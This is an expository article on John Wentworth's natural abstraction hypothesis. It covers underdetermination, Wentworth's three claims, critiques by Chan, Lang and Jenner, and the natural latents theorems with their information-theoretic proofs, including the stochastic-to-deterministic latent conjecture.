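# The natural abstraction hypothesis and whether different models learn corresponding concepts

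## The hypothesis and what counts as the same concept

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many different learners facing the same world, whether people or artificial neural networks, will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, such as tree, gear or temperature. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), developed it in 2020 and 2021. An abstraction, or concept, in this sense is a summary of part of the world that keeps the information relevant to other parts and drops the rest. The hypothesis interests alignment researchers because people's wishes are about things like trees and friends, not the positions of atoms, and a machine needs some internal counterpart of those things to act on those wishes.

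The hypothesis is hard to state exactly, because two models can agree on every prediction while their internals look nothing alike. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a post from Wentworth's line of research, gives a toy example. Alice has a long list of numbers and explains them as independent rolls of one biased die. Bob explains the same numbers with a large, messy neural network. When they try to bet against each other, their odds are about the same. The numbers are observables, the variables that both models predict. The die's bias is a latent variable, or latent, which is an unobserved variable that Alice's model uses to explain the observables. Bob's network has no part labelled "bias", so whether it contains the bias depends on what counts as containing it.

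### Same predictions, different insides

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, W. V. O. Quine (1975) asked whether every scientific theory has a rival that fits all possible observations equally well and yet contradicts it. Some apparent rivals differ only in their labels. For example, swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook produces a text that contradicts the original. Quine therefore counted two formulations as one theory if they have the same observable consequences and some systematic re-reading of the terms makes one logically equivalent to the other. *Evolution of Quine’s Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015) recounts that Quine had earlier held that irreconcilable rivals always exist. In 1975 he retreated to the more practical claim that a re-reading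 that reconciles two systems might exist but stay "forever undiscovered". Much the same problem applies to neural networks, since a translation between two of them may exist without anyone being able to find it.

Quine left the stronger claim open. *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) proves it for a large class of theories: all consistent ones whose axioms a computer program could list and that posit infinitely many unobservable entities. So identical predictions do not in general guarantee identical internal structure, even after generous relabelling.

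A milder version of the problem concerns finite data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with the infinitely many curves that pass through any finite set of points. Those curves differ at points not yet measured, so new data keeps ruling some of them out. Alice and Bob's problem is worse because no further roll will distinguish their models.

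The encyclopedia notes that Larry Laudan replied to the more dramatic readings of Quine that a logically possible alternative need not be a reasonable one. Wentworth argues similarly about learners. In AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he grants that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with noise in the middle. But he expects evolution and network training to favour something more orderly, because they select for solutions that still work after small changes to the system's parameters or data.

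There is some evidence that Wentworth is right about people. Babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. Wentworth estimates that there are around $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. Each labelled example can at best halve the number of candidates, so a baby working by elimination would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples. Something must have narrowed the candidates before the baby heard the word. But the baby and the parent have the same kind of brain. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review and critique of Wentworth's programme, that similarity among human minds is only weak evidence about minds in general.

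Neural networks provide more learners to compare. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* observes that in many networks, across a reasonable variety of architectures and datasets, "tree" corresponds to one neuron, one channel, or one direction in the space of a few neurons' activations. But a commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* remarks that training a network to predict English captions for pictures strongly favors learning the concepts of English speakers. Part of the readable structure may therefore come from people's own concepts, which would be little evidence of what the world imposes on every learner.

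### Wentworth's three claims

*Alignment By Default*, which was out by August 2020, already called "tree" a natural abstraction. The statement that later work usually cites came the next spring, when Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, published by mid-April, split the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant "far away".
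- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: learners of many different designs arrive at roughly these same summaries and reason with them.

"Far away" can mean distant in space or time, or more loosely any part of the world that interacts with the system only through intermediaries. Wentworth's standard illustration is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Even slight uncertainty about their starting positions grows with every collision, until an observer can't predict anything about the individual balls. The only information that survives is about the quantities the dynamics conserve, which are the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Those are the variables of the ideal gas law. Similarly, a gear contains a vast number of jiggling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds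 only to the gear's angle of rotation.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. To test them, one would run a detailed low-level simulation of something realistic, compute which information reaches distant parts of it, and check whether that information is low-dimensional and whether people recognise it. He calls convergence a more mathematical claim. Ideally, theorems would state which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, though he expected that researchers would need experiments to find out which theorems to look for. In 2021 he was not sure what those theorems should be, and he wrote that researchers lacked even the tools for a test.

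The three claims can fail separately. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that two independently trained systems converge on the same internal distinction even though it has no adequate human description. Convergence would then hold without human-compatibility. The world might also abstract well in so many ways that different systems settle on different abstractions. The commenter who raised the point about captions distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good low-dimensional summaries exist, from a "unique" one, that each phenomenon has a single natural summary. The commenter takes the persistence of rival scientific schools as evidence against uniqueness. Another commenter cites traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by picturing how a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this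 island for an emergency refuge.

Wentworth claims in that discussion that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, which is a weaker claim than uniqueness. On his view, no two natural abstractions are arbitrarily close together, so if two minds have sufficiently similar concepts, they have the same one. Minds need not share all their abstractions, he says, and a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island may never use the concept "snow". Chan, Lang and Jenner describe how discreteness could fail. One system could track a gear's speed of rotation, another its temperature, and others any weighted sum of the two, and smoothly changing the weights would give a continuum of slightly different concepts. The navigation case is evidence against the view that all people share the same concepts. It is weaker evidence against discreteness, because the anthropologists lacked the navigators' concept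 altogether rather than having a slightly different version of it.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also distinguish a separate mathematical claim, that redundant or conserved information is the right formal description of natural abstractions. Learners could converge on the same abstractions even if that description were wrong.

### Measuring what one variable tells about another

Defining exactly when two models share a concept requires a little information theory, which we can introduce with coins. Suppose that half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin of type $B$ and flips it twice, with results $X_1$ and $X_2$. $B$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are random variables, which are quantities with a probability for each value they might take.

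The entropy of a variable measures uncertainty about it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

A person who does not know which type of coin came out of the bag thinks heads and tails equally likely, so $H(X_1)$ is 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(X_1 \mid B)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $B$. Here it is about 0.47 bits, since even a 90% coin sometimes lands tails. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the flip and the type of coin, which is how much knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other. In general, if $H(Y \mid X) = 0$, then $X$ determines $Y$.

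The two flips are not independent of each other, because a first head makes the 90% coin more likely and so raises the chance of a second head from 50% to 82%. They are independent given $B$. For someone who already knows the type of coin, the first result changes nothing about the second, and

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid b) = P(x_1 \mid b)\,P(x_2 \mid b)$$

Real systems seldom satisfy such an equation exactly, so the theory needs a measure of how badly one fails. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution $P$ and a simplified one $Q$:

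$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes from $P$ with a code designed for $Q$. The code needs about 0.32 extra bits if it treats the two flips as unrelated, and none if it treats them as independent given $B$. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use this measure to state their approximate results in *Natural Latents*. An independence claim holds to within $\epsilon$ bits if the divergence between the true distribution and one built to obey the claim is at most $\epsilon$. They show that for the claim "$X$ determines $Y$", the same measure reduces to $H(Y \mid X)$.

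For anyone who sees only the flips, $B$ is a latent. A representation is the vector of activations that a neural network produces for an input at a given layer, which an experimenter can read out. If Bob's network is given a hundred die rolls, for instance, some middle layer might return 512 numbers. Those numbers are a function of the input, so they are random variables too, and a theorem about latents can apply to them if they meet its conditions.

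### Five strengths of correspondence

A correspondence is a relation that lets someone recover a concept in one model from another model. Theorists and experimenters often mean different relations when they write that models have "the same" concepts. The table orders these relations from strongest to weakest, starting with guarantees about a concept's whole content and ending with partial resemblance.

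| Correspondence | Condition | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent determines the other | Conditional entropy near zero in both directions | Theorems about natural latents |
| One latent is a function of the other | Conditional entropy near zero in one direction | Theorems from shared predictions or from shortest programs; experiments where the true latent is known |
| Representations agree up to a linear map | $r_B(x) \approx W r_A(x) + c$ for all inputs $x$ | Theorems on when outputs fix a representation; translation between networks; prediction of brain activity from a network's activations |
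| Inputs have the same neighbours | The inputs closest to $x$ in one network are mostly those closest to $x$ in the other | Surveys of trained networks; people's judgements of similarity |
| Some individual features match | One direction in each network responds to the same inputs | Matching of neurons and other single features |

In the die case, mutual determination would mean that certain activations in Bob's network fix the probability of every face and contain nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents determine each other. Roughly, a latent is natural if it makes the observables independent of one another and can be recovered from any one of them. Latents that determine each other carry the same information but may encode it in very different forms. A message and its encrypted copy determine each other for anyone who has the key, so the bias could be fully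 present in Bob's network and still be unreadable in practice.

The one-way relation allows one side to contain extra information. Bob's activations might determine the bias and also record the last few rolls. Alternatively, Alice might have the extra information, if Bob's activations held only the rate of ones and twos, which the bias determines along with much more. The relation is easy to satisfy when one side contains enough information. *Alignment By Default* describes a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. The simulation's state determines every fact about the trees, but nothing in it marks where the trees are, and working that out is the hard part. A finding that concept A is a function of model B is therefore more informative when the relevant part of B is smaller and more accessible.

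Requiring a linear map between two representations rules out cases where one is an encrypted version of the other. If one network represents the chance of a one and the chance of a six on separate axes, and another represents their sum and difference, a small matrix converts either representation into the other. When the matrix is invertible, each representation determines the other, so in theory this criterion is stricter than mutual determination. It is lower in the table because it relates whole activation vectors without showing that any part of them is a concept, and because experimenters fit the matrix on a sample of inputs and accept an imperfect fit.

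Agreement about which inputs are neighbours does not provide a way to translate between two models' representations. Alice's and Bob's models might both place lists with many sixes close together, but that alone would not tell Alice how to read the chance of a six from Bob's activations. A linear map between the representations does not guarantee that the models agree about neighbours either, since stretching one axis a hundredfold is linear and can change which inputs lie closest. Evidence about neighbours is prominent in discussions of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says it is unclear how far this proposal holds, though most results show some convergence between models trained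 for similar tasks. Models whose overall geometry agrees may still use it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) describes language models with similar representations that disagree in their reasoning.

Matches between individual features are inherently partial. Two networks might each have a unit that becomes more active as the share of sixes rises, but have nothing else in common. The early evidence that Chan, Lang and Jenner collected on this point is mixed. Image networks often develop similar circuits and highly correlated neurons, but a 2015 comparison by Li and colleagues also found features that appeared in one network and not in others. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on group composition, a small algebraic task, in a 2023 study. They found that networks with the same architecture still learned different representations when given the same data in the same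 order.

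## Natural latents: a theorem from shared predictions

Before natural latents, Wentworth tried to define an abstraction as the information about a system that still matters far away from it. Critics found gaps in his early theorems, and the later theorem about shared predictions closes some of those gaps.

### Information that survives a long chain

In the party game Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and usually only something crude about it, such as its length, reaches the end. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth applies this idea to the physical world. Information about a toaster's temperature reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air, and each layer depends on the toaster only through the layer before it. Call the original message $M_0$ and the successive layers $M_1, M_2, \dots$. The mutual information $I(M_0; M_n)$ cannot rise from one layer to the next,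 because each layer gets all its information about $M_0$ from the previous one. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must level off, so layers far enough down the line lose almost no further information about $M_0$.

Wentworth also worked out what carries the surviving information. Let $f_n(M_n)$ stand for $P(M_0 \mid M_n)$, the probabilities that an observer of layer $n$ would assign to the possible original messages. For variables with finitely many values, Leon Lang's note *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* shows that $M_1$ and $M_2$ contain equal amounts of information about $M_0$ exactly when $f_1(M_1) = f_2(M_2)$ for every pair of values that can occur together. Perfectly preserved information is therefore about some quantity that an observer can calculate from either layer with the same result. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. If the layers are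 snapshots of an isolated gas at successive times, the gas's energy is an example.

The constraint may hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first string and throws the first away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, so no string matches its parent exactly. But the average length changes less with each generation, because the errors average out over more strings. Even after infinitely many generations, the average's error relative to the original length has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$.

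Chan, Lang and Jenner formalised the telephone theorem for their 2023 review and concluded that it gives less support than Wentworth had suggested to the idea that distant parts of a system interact through a low-dimensional summary. In *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the review, they point out that the theorem puts no limit on the summary's size. It applies equally to a chain in which every layer copies the previous one perfectly, where the "summary" is the entire message. They add that, at every finite layer, the probability that the constraint holds exactly can be zero, as it is with the strings.

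Wentworth's other main result from this period concerns the consequences of having a small summary. A sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that retains everything the data reveal about the parameters behind them. For any number of independent draws from a normal distribution, two numbers are enough: the sum of the draws and the sum of their squares. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* starts from a classical theorem about such cases. Under mild conditions, independent draws from one distribution have a sufficient statistic of fixed size if and only if the distribution has what statisticians call exponential-family form:

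$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, e^{\,f(\theta)\cdot\sum_i g(x_i)} \prod_i h(x_i)$$

The parameters and the data interact only through the sum of the $g(x_i)$, so that sum is the summary. $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Wentworth extended the theorem to dependent variables that each interact directly with only a few neighbours. If such a system can be summarised in far fewer dimensions than it has variables, all but a few of the terms in its distribution must take the exponential form.

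Wentworth hoped to show that natural abstractions lead to distributions of this kind, which are easy to calculate with. Lang rigorously proved the generalised theorem, but Wentworth's argument connecting it to abstractions was wrong. Wentworth told the reviewers he thought the connection itself was 80% likely to be false.

Nate Soares, who had pursued similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a review of Wentworth's work the same month. When he asked Wentworth how the mathematics applied to an ordinary concept such as "window", he learned that a central theorem about redundant information required infinitely many variables, although there are only finitely many windows. Soares also found an example in which the mutual information of the infinite system was not the limit of the mutual information in ever larger finite ones, so the theorem might not be informative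 even about very large finite systems. Chan, Lang and Jenner had a similar concern. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases it long before it could affect another galaxy. Most human concepts seem to be useful at such intermediate distances, which a theorem about infinite distance doesn't cover.

In his reply to Chan, Lang and Jenner, Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right goal but said he had not yet known how best to handle them. He also accepted that his results did not cover how a mind encodes an abstraction, and that he had overclaimed about low-dimensional summaries. He disagreed with one objection, that his definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables.

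### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem that Wentworth and Lorell published in 2025 needs only two observables and has explicit error bounds, so it answers the objection about infinite limits. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each model has its own latent, $\Lambda^A$ or $\Lambda^B$. The models must agree about the observables:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^A) = P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^B)$$

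Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else. Each latent must also satisfy mediation, which means that the observables are independent given the latent, as the two coin flips were given the type of coin. When mediation is only approximate, its error is $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information that the observables still share given the latent.

The other condition, redundancy, is that someone can work out the latent from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ are both zero in the exact case, and at most some small $\epsilon$ in the approximate case. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of the bike's frame. The colour probably doesn't mediate between the patches, since neighbouring patches also share lighting and the edges of the same tubes. Conversely, the bias of a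 die mediates between two rolls but is not redundant, because one roll reveals very little about it.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For a gas at equilibrium, temperature is a natural latent over the detailed states of well-separated chunks of the gas. A moderately large chunk is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk reveals almost nothing about the motion in another. The idea behind the telephone theorem gives another example. If a system conserves one part of its state over $T$ steps and thoroughly scrambles the rest, the conserved part is approximately a natural latent between the initial state and the state after $T$ steps.

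### Why a mediator determines any redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell prove (Theorem 1) that if two latents $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ are defined over the same observables, and $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation while $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Suppose instead that for some value of $\Lambda$, $\Lambda'$ could still be either "red" or "blue". By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that value, so sometimes $X_1$ would indicate red while $X_2$ indicated blue. This contradicts redundancy, which requires each observable alone to determine $\Lambda'$.

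For approximate conditions, write $\epsilon_{med}$ for the mediation error of $\Lambda$, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ for the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing $X_1$ or $X_2$. The bound is

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove it by manipulating diagrams, but for two observables it also follows from standard identities. Take someone who knows $\Lambda$ and wants to know $\Lambda'$. Learning $X_1$ as well would leave at most $\epsilon_1$ bits of uncertainty, so

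$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + \epsilon_1$$

The remaining term measures what $X_1$ reveals about $\Lambda'$. It cannot exceed what $X_1$ reveals about $X_2$ and $\Lambda'$ together, which splits into two parts:

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid X_2, \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + \epsilon_2$$

The last step holds because $X_2$ leaves at most $\epsilon_2$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$. The argument does not depend on how the two latents vary together, which is convenient because neither Alice's model nor Bob's contains any information about the other's latent.

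Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with coins. Carol thinks a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Let $\Lambda$ be the coin's bias and $\Lambda'$ the majority result of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{med}$ is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. The exceptions arise mostly when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a prior probability of about 6%, and the majority is then uncertain by up to a bit, which suggests an error of roughly 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation, which sums over all $1001^2$ pairs of head counts, gives 0.058 bits.

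If we allow that error for both batches, the bound is about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so $\epsilon_1$ is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty, for someone who knows the bias, is about 0.04 bits, so the inequality is fairly tight here. However, the majority is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation badly. 700 heads in one batch predicts about 700 in the next, and the majority discards that information.

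The theorem implies that any mediator determines a natural latent, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator, in that every other mediator contains at least its information. The theorem also implies that a natural latent determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Any two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, exactly or to within the error bound. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had already derived approximate versions of these three results in 2024, using two batches of 1,000 die rolls as its example.

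Wentworth and Lorell think these properties could explain why different minds converge. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel would benefit from keeping the smallest mediator. If a system must cope with losing some of its inputs, it would help to track information that appears in all of them. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved that training produces either result.

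### Why it helps to group the observables

The quality of the approximation depends heavily on what counts as one observable. A single roll gives little information about a die's bias, so the bias is a poor natural latent over 1,000 separate rolls. One can weaken redundancy to require only that any 999 of the rolls reveal the bias, but the error in Wentworth and Lorell's bound grows with the number of observables. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

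The bag of coins from the previous section shows how much grouping can help. One flip leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the type of coin, but ten flips leave only about 0.003 bits. The type is therefore a very good natural latent over two batches of ten flips, but a bad one over two single flips.

Grouping works less well for a latent that can vary continuously. If the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, a second batch as long as the first adds about half a bit of information about its exact value, however long the batches are, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth, say, makes it easier to recover from either batch, but the rounded number explains less of what the batches share. The half bit does become a smaller fraction of the shared information as batches grow, since two batches of 1,000 flips share about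 3.9 bits and longer batches share more. So the bias of a die or coin is a natural latent in a looser sense than the type of coin in the bag.

### When Alice can guarantee a translation

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and both their latents satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell's Theorem 2 shows that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

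One direction follows from Theorem 1. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so his determines hers. The other direction assumes that Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he chooses. Bob can choose $X_1$ itself, which satisfies mediation because once he knows $X_1$, nothing about it remains uncertain, so it can't be correlated with anything else. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have chosen $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$, which makes it redundant.

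The argument for necessity is therefore only as strong as the reasons to think Bob might memorise an observable instead of explaining it. A program could do this by storing the first half of a recording and consulting it to predict the second half. If we could rule out such a model, for example because Bob has too little memory, Alice might get her guarantee under weaker conditions. Wentworth and Lorell accordingly describe their conditions as the most general ones "absent further constraints".

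The sufficiency half holds under weaker conditions than Theorem 2 states, because Theorem 1 does not require the redundant latent to be a mediator as well. If Alice can recover a concept from either observable, such as the colour of the bike, Bob's latent must determine that concept, even if the concept explains only a small part of what the observables share. Whether Alice's latent is also a mediator matters when she wants it to contain all the shared information, or wants it and another natural latent to determine each other.

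The theorem guarantees that one latent is a function of the other and, if both are natural, that each determines the other. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can find or compute the function. Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about encoding therefore applies to the 2025 theorem as well, because Bob's latent could still be like an encrypted message without its key. Approximate guarantees limit only the average error, so a remaining uncertainty of 0.01 bits is compatible with a translation that is perfect 99% of the time and no better than a coin flip in a recognisable 1% of cases.

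Wentworth and Lorell see uses for the theorem beyond AI. Physicists expect a new theory to reproduce the successful parts of the old one, as general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. If a concept in the old theory is a natural latent over two parts of the world, and the old theory predicts those parts correctly, then any later theory that also predicts them and explains how they interact must contain the concept in some form. A scientist could check whether a concept is a natural latent without knowing what the later theory will be.

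### Whether Alice and Bob divide the world alike

Alice and Bob must agree on what $X_1$ and $X_2$ are, which Chan, Lang and Jenner regard as a serious gap. They imagine two particles that are always either both on the left or both on the right. The two positions contain redundant information, since either one reveals the side. But a physicist could equally describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. In the reviewers' example, those two numbers share no information, so the redundant latent disappears although the physical system is the same. Duplicating variables causes the opposite problem. If a list contains every variable twice, all of its information counts as redundant because it survives the loss of any one entry.

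Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred way to divide the world into variables. Causes act locally, so separate patches of space and time can sensibly be treated as separate variables, and a mind's senses also sample the world patch by patch. How each mind encodes a patch doesn't matter, because an invertible re-encoding of $X_1$ alone leaves every entropy in the theorem unchanged. Only descriptions that mix distant patches cause problems. One of the reviewers answered that the centre of mass is a reasonable description that does mix distant patches, and that many small local changes of variables can add up to one that mixes everything. Wentworth's reply seems most convincing for two networks that receive the same pixels or text, because the experimenter can fix the division in advance. It is less convincing for a person and a machine with different senses.

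The theorem also requires Bob's latent to account for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Many trained systems should come close. If a network reads $X_1$, compresses it into an internal state, and predicts $X_2$ from that state as well as anyone could from $X_1$ itself, then the whole state is a mediator. A single feature that detects trees is not enough, because two halves of a landscape photograph also share their weather and season. The theorem can show that "tree" is somewhere in Bob's state if trees can be recognised from either half alone, but it can't show that Bob's network represents "tree" separately from everything else. Condensation, a theory covered later, extends the approach to models with many latents.

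### When no natural latent exists

The most demanding assumption is that a natural latent exists. In the exact case, redundancy requires functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ every time. Mediation requires the observables to be independent given that shared value. We can write the joint probabilities as a table with a row for each value of $X_1$ and a column for each value of $X_2$. An exact natural latent exists if we can rearrange the rows and columns so that all the nonzero entries fall into separate blocks, with the two observables independent inside each block. The latent is the label of the block. For example, if two random strings have identical first halves and unrelated second halves, the shared half is the label.

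Noise can destroy this structure. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be fair bits that differ 10% of the time. The two combinations in which they agree have probability 0.45 each, and the other two have probability 0.05 each. Since no combination is impossible, the table has only one block, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ can match every time only if they are constant. A constant can't account for the $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits of mutual information between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so no exact natural latent exists.

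Information theorists had met this gap in the 1970s. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner studied the largest amount of information that two people can extract in identical form, one from $X_1$ and the other from $X_2$:

$$C_{GK} = \max_V H(V) \quad \text{with } H(V \mid X_1) = H(V \mid X_2) = 0$$

In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, this is the entropy of the largest redundant latent. Two years later, Aaron Wyner studied the least information that a variable must contain about the pair in order to explain their correlation:

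$$C_W = \min_V I(X_1, X_2; V) \quad \text{with } I(X_1; X_2 \mid V) = 0$$

This is the information content of the most economical mediator. The mutual information always lies between the two quantities:

$$C_{GK} \le I(X_1; X_2) \le C_W$$

For the noisy bits, the three values are 0, 0.53 and 0.87. Wyner's value of 0.87 comes from a model in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ each copy a hidden fair bit, with independent errors about 5.3% of the time.

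For variables with finitely many values, an exact natural latent exists precisely when the three quantities are equal. To see why, let $V$ be any variable that both people can extract. The shared information then splits into two parts:

$$I(X_1; X_2) = H(V) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid V)$$

$V$ is a mediator exactly when the last term is zero, that is, when $H(V)$ equals the mutual information. In that case $H(V)$ is also as small as Wyner's bound allows.

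In the noisy-bits example, Alice may use $X_1$ as her latent and Bob may use $X_2$. Their predictions are identical and both latents satisfy mediation, but knowing Bob's latent still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's one-bit latent.

Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Gács and Körner showed that the two people can extract almost no common information per pair, even from a long series of independent noisy pairs and with a small chance of disagreement allowed. Grouping worked with the bag of coins because all the flips in both batches depended on one coin. So we should expect natural latents where many parts of the world contain information about the same cause, as the chunks of a gas do. Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent need not exist, even approximately, and how often one does is an empirical question.

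### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker version of redundancy. It required only that each observable add almost nothing to what the other reveals about the latent, so that $I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1)$ and $I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2)$ are small. They call a mediator that meets this condition a stochastic natural latent. The kind described so far, whose value either observable alone nearly determines, is a deterministic natural latent.

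A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives an example. Suppose the temperature determines both whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples, and both happen over roughly the same range of temperatures. Once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at your skin. You still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. The deterministic latent is whether the temperature lies in the range that fogs the mirror.

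Alice can guarantee less when the latents are stochastic than when they are deterministic. With stochastic latents, Bob's latent contains everything that Alice's reveals about the observables, but hers may also include random detail that his doesn't determine. In a draft dated March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell therefore promised only that one agent's latents could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. When they released the deterministic version that September, they wrote that the stochastic one had put an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything".

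Stochastic latents have advantages too. They are relatively easy to look for in data, since one can search for three variables where each mediates between the other two. They can also have smaller errors, as in the noisy bits example. The table shows the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors under each definition.

| Latent for the noisy bits | Mediation error (bits) | Total error, deterministic definition | Total error, stochastic definition |
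|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| A copy of $X_1$ | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | 0 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The hidden bit has a total error of 0.34 under the stochastic definition, but every deterministic latent for these bits has a total error of at least 0.47. If such gaps could grow without limit, we could not infer from a good stochastic latent that a translatable, deterministic one existed. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the gap is always modest, and in April 2025 they posted *$500 Bounty Problem*, which offered a reward for a proof.

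That August, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of their own. It started from a stochastic latent and resampled it, replacing it with a random draw based on one observable alone, so that the other observable adds nothing about it. They then looked for a latent with errors no larger than the resampled latent's, such that reducing any one error would increase another. They argued that values of this latent with the same implications could be merged, and that the merged latent would be deterministic. But in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they worked through the proof for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw, a step that could increase the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the flaw and withdrew the proof.

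Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In their numerical searches over pairs of two-valued and three-valued observables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For fair bits like those in the table, they almost had a proof. They also showed that some deterministic latent, either a constant or a copy of one observable, always has an error no larger than the smallest of $I(X_1; X_2)$, $H(X_1 \mid X_2)$ and $H(X_2 \mid X_1)$. In January 2026 they speculated that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two.

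Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell proved the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, after about a month of work with large language models. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most $C$ times that of any stochastic latent, where $C$ is the same for all distributions. Lorell obtained $C = 1771$. Others soon reduced it to 698 and then to 96, and extended the result to more than two observables, with a bound that depends on the number of observables.

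The theorem needs to add the errors together. Suppose we instead require the deterministic latent to be at least as good at mediation as the stochastic one, and compare only their redundancy errors. Take a stochastic latent for the noisy bits that equals $X_1$ with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is slightly below that of a constant, so the constant doesn't qualify. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times that of the stochastic latent. As the 1% probability is lowered toward zero, this ratio grows without limit.

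The size of $C$ matters in practice. With $C = 96$, a stochastic latent whose errors total 0.01 bits guarantees that some deterministic latent has errors of at most 0.96 bits. For two fair bits that guarantee is useless, because a constant or a copy of one bit always does better. Known examples show that $C$ must be at least 1.948. If the true value is close to that, a good stochastic latent found in data would reliably indicate that a nearly as good deterministic latent exists, although the proof doesn't give a practical way to construct it.

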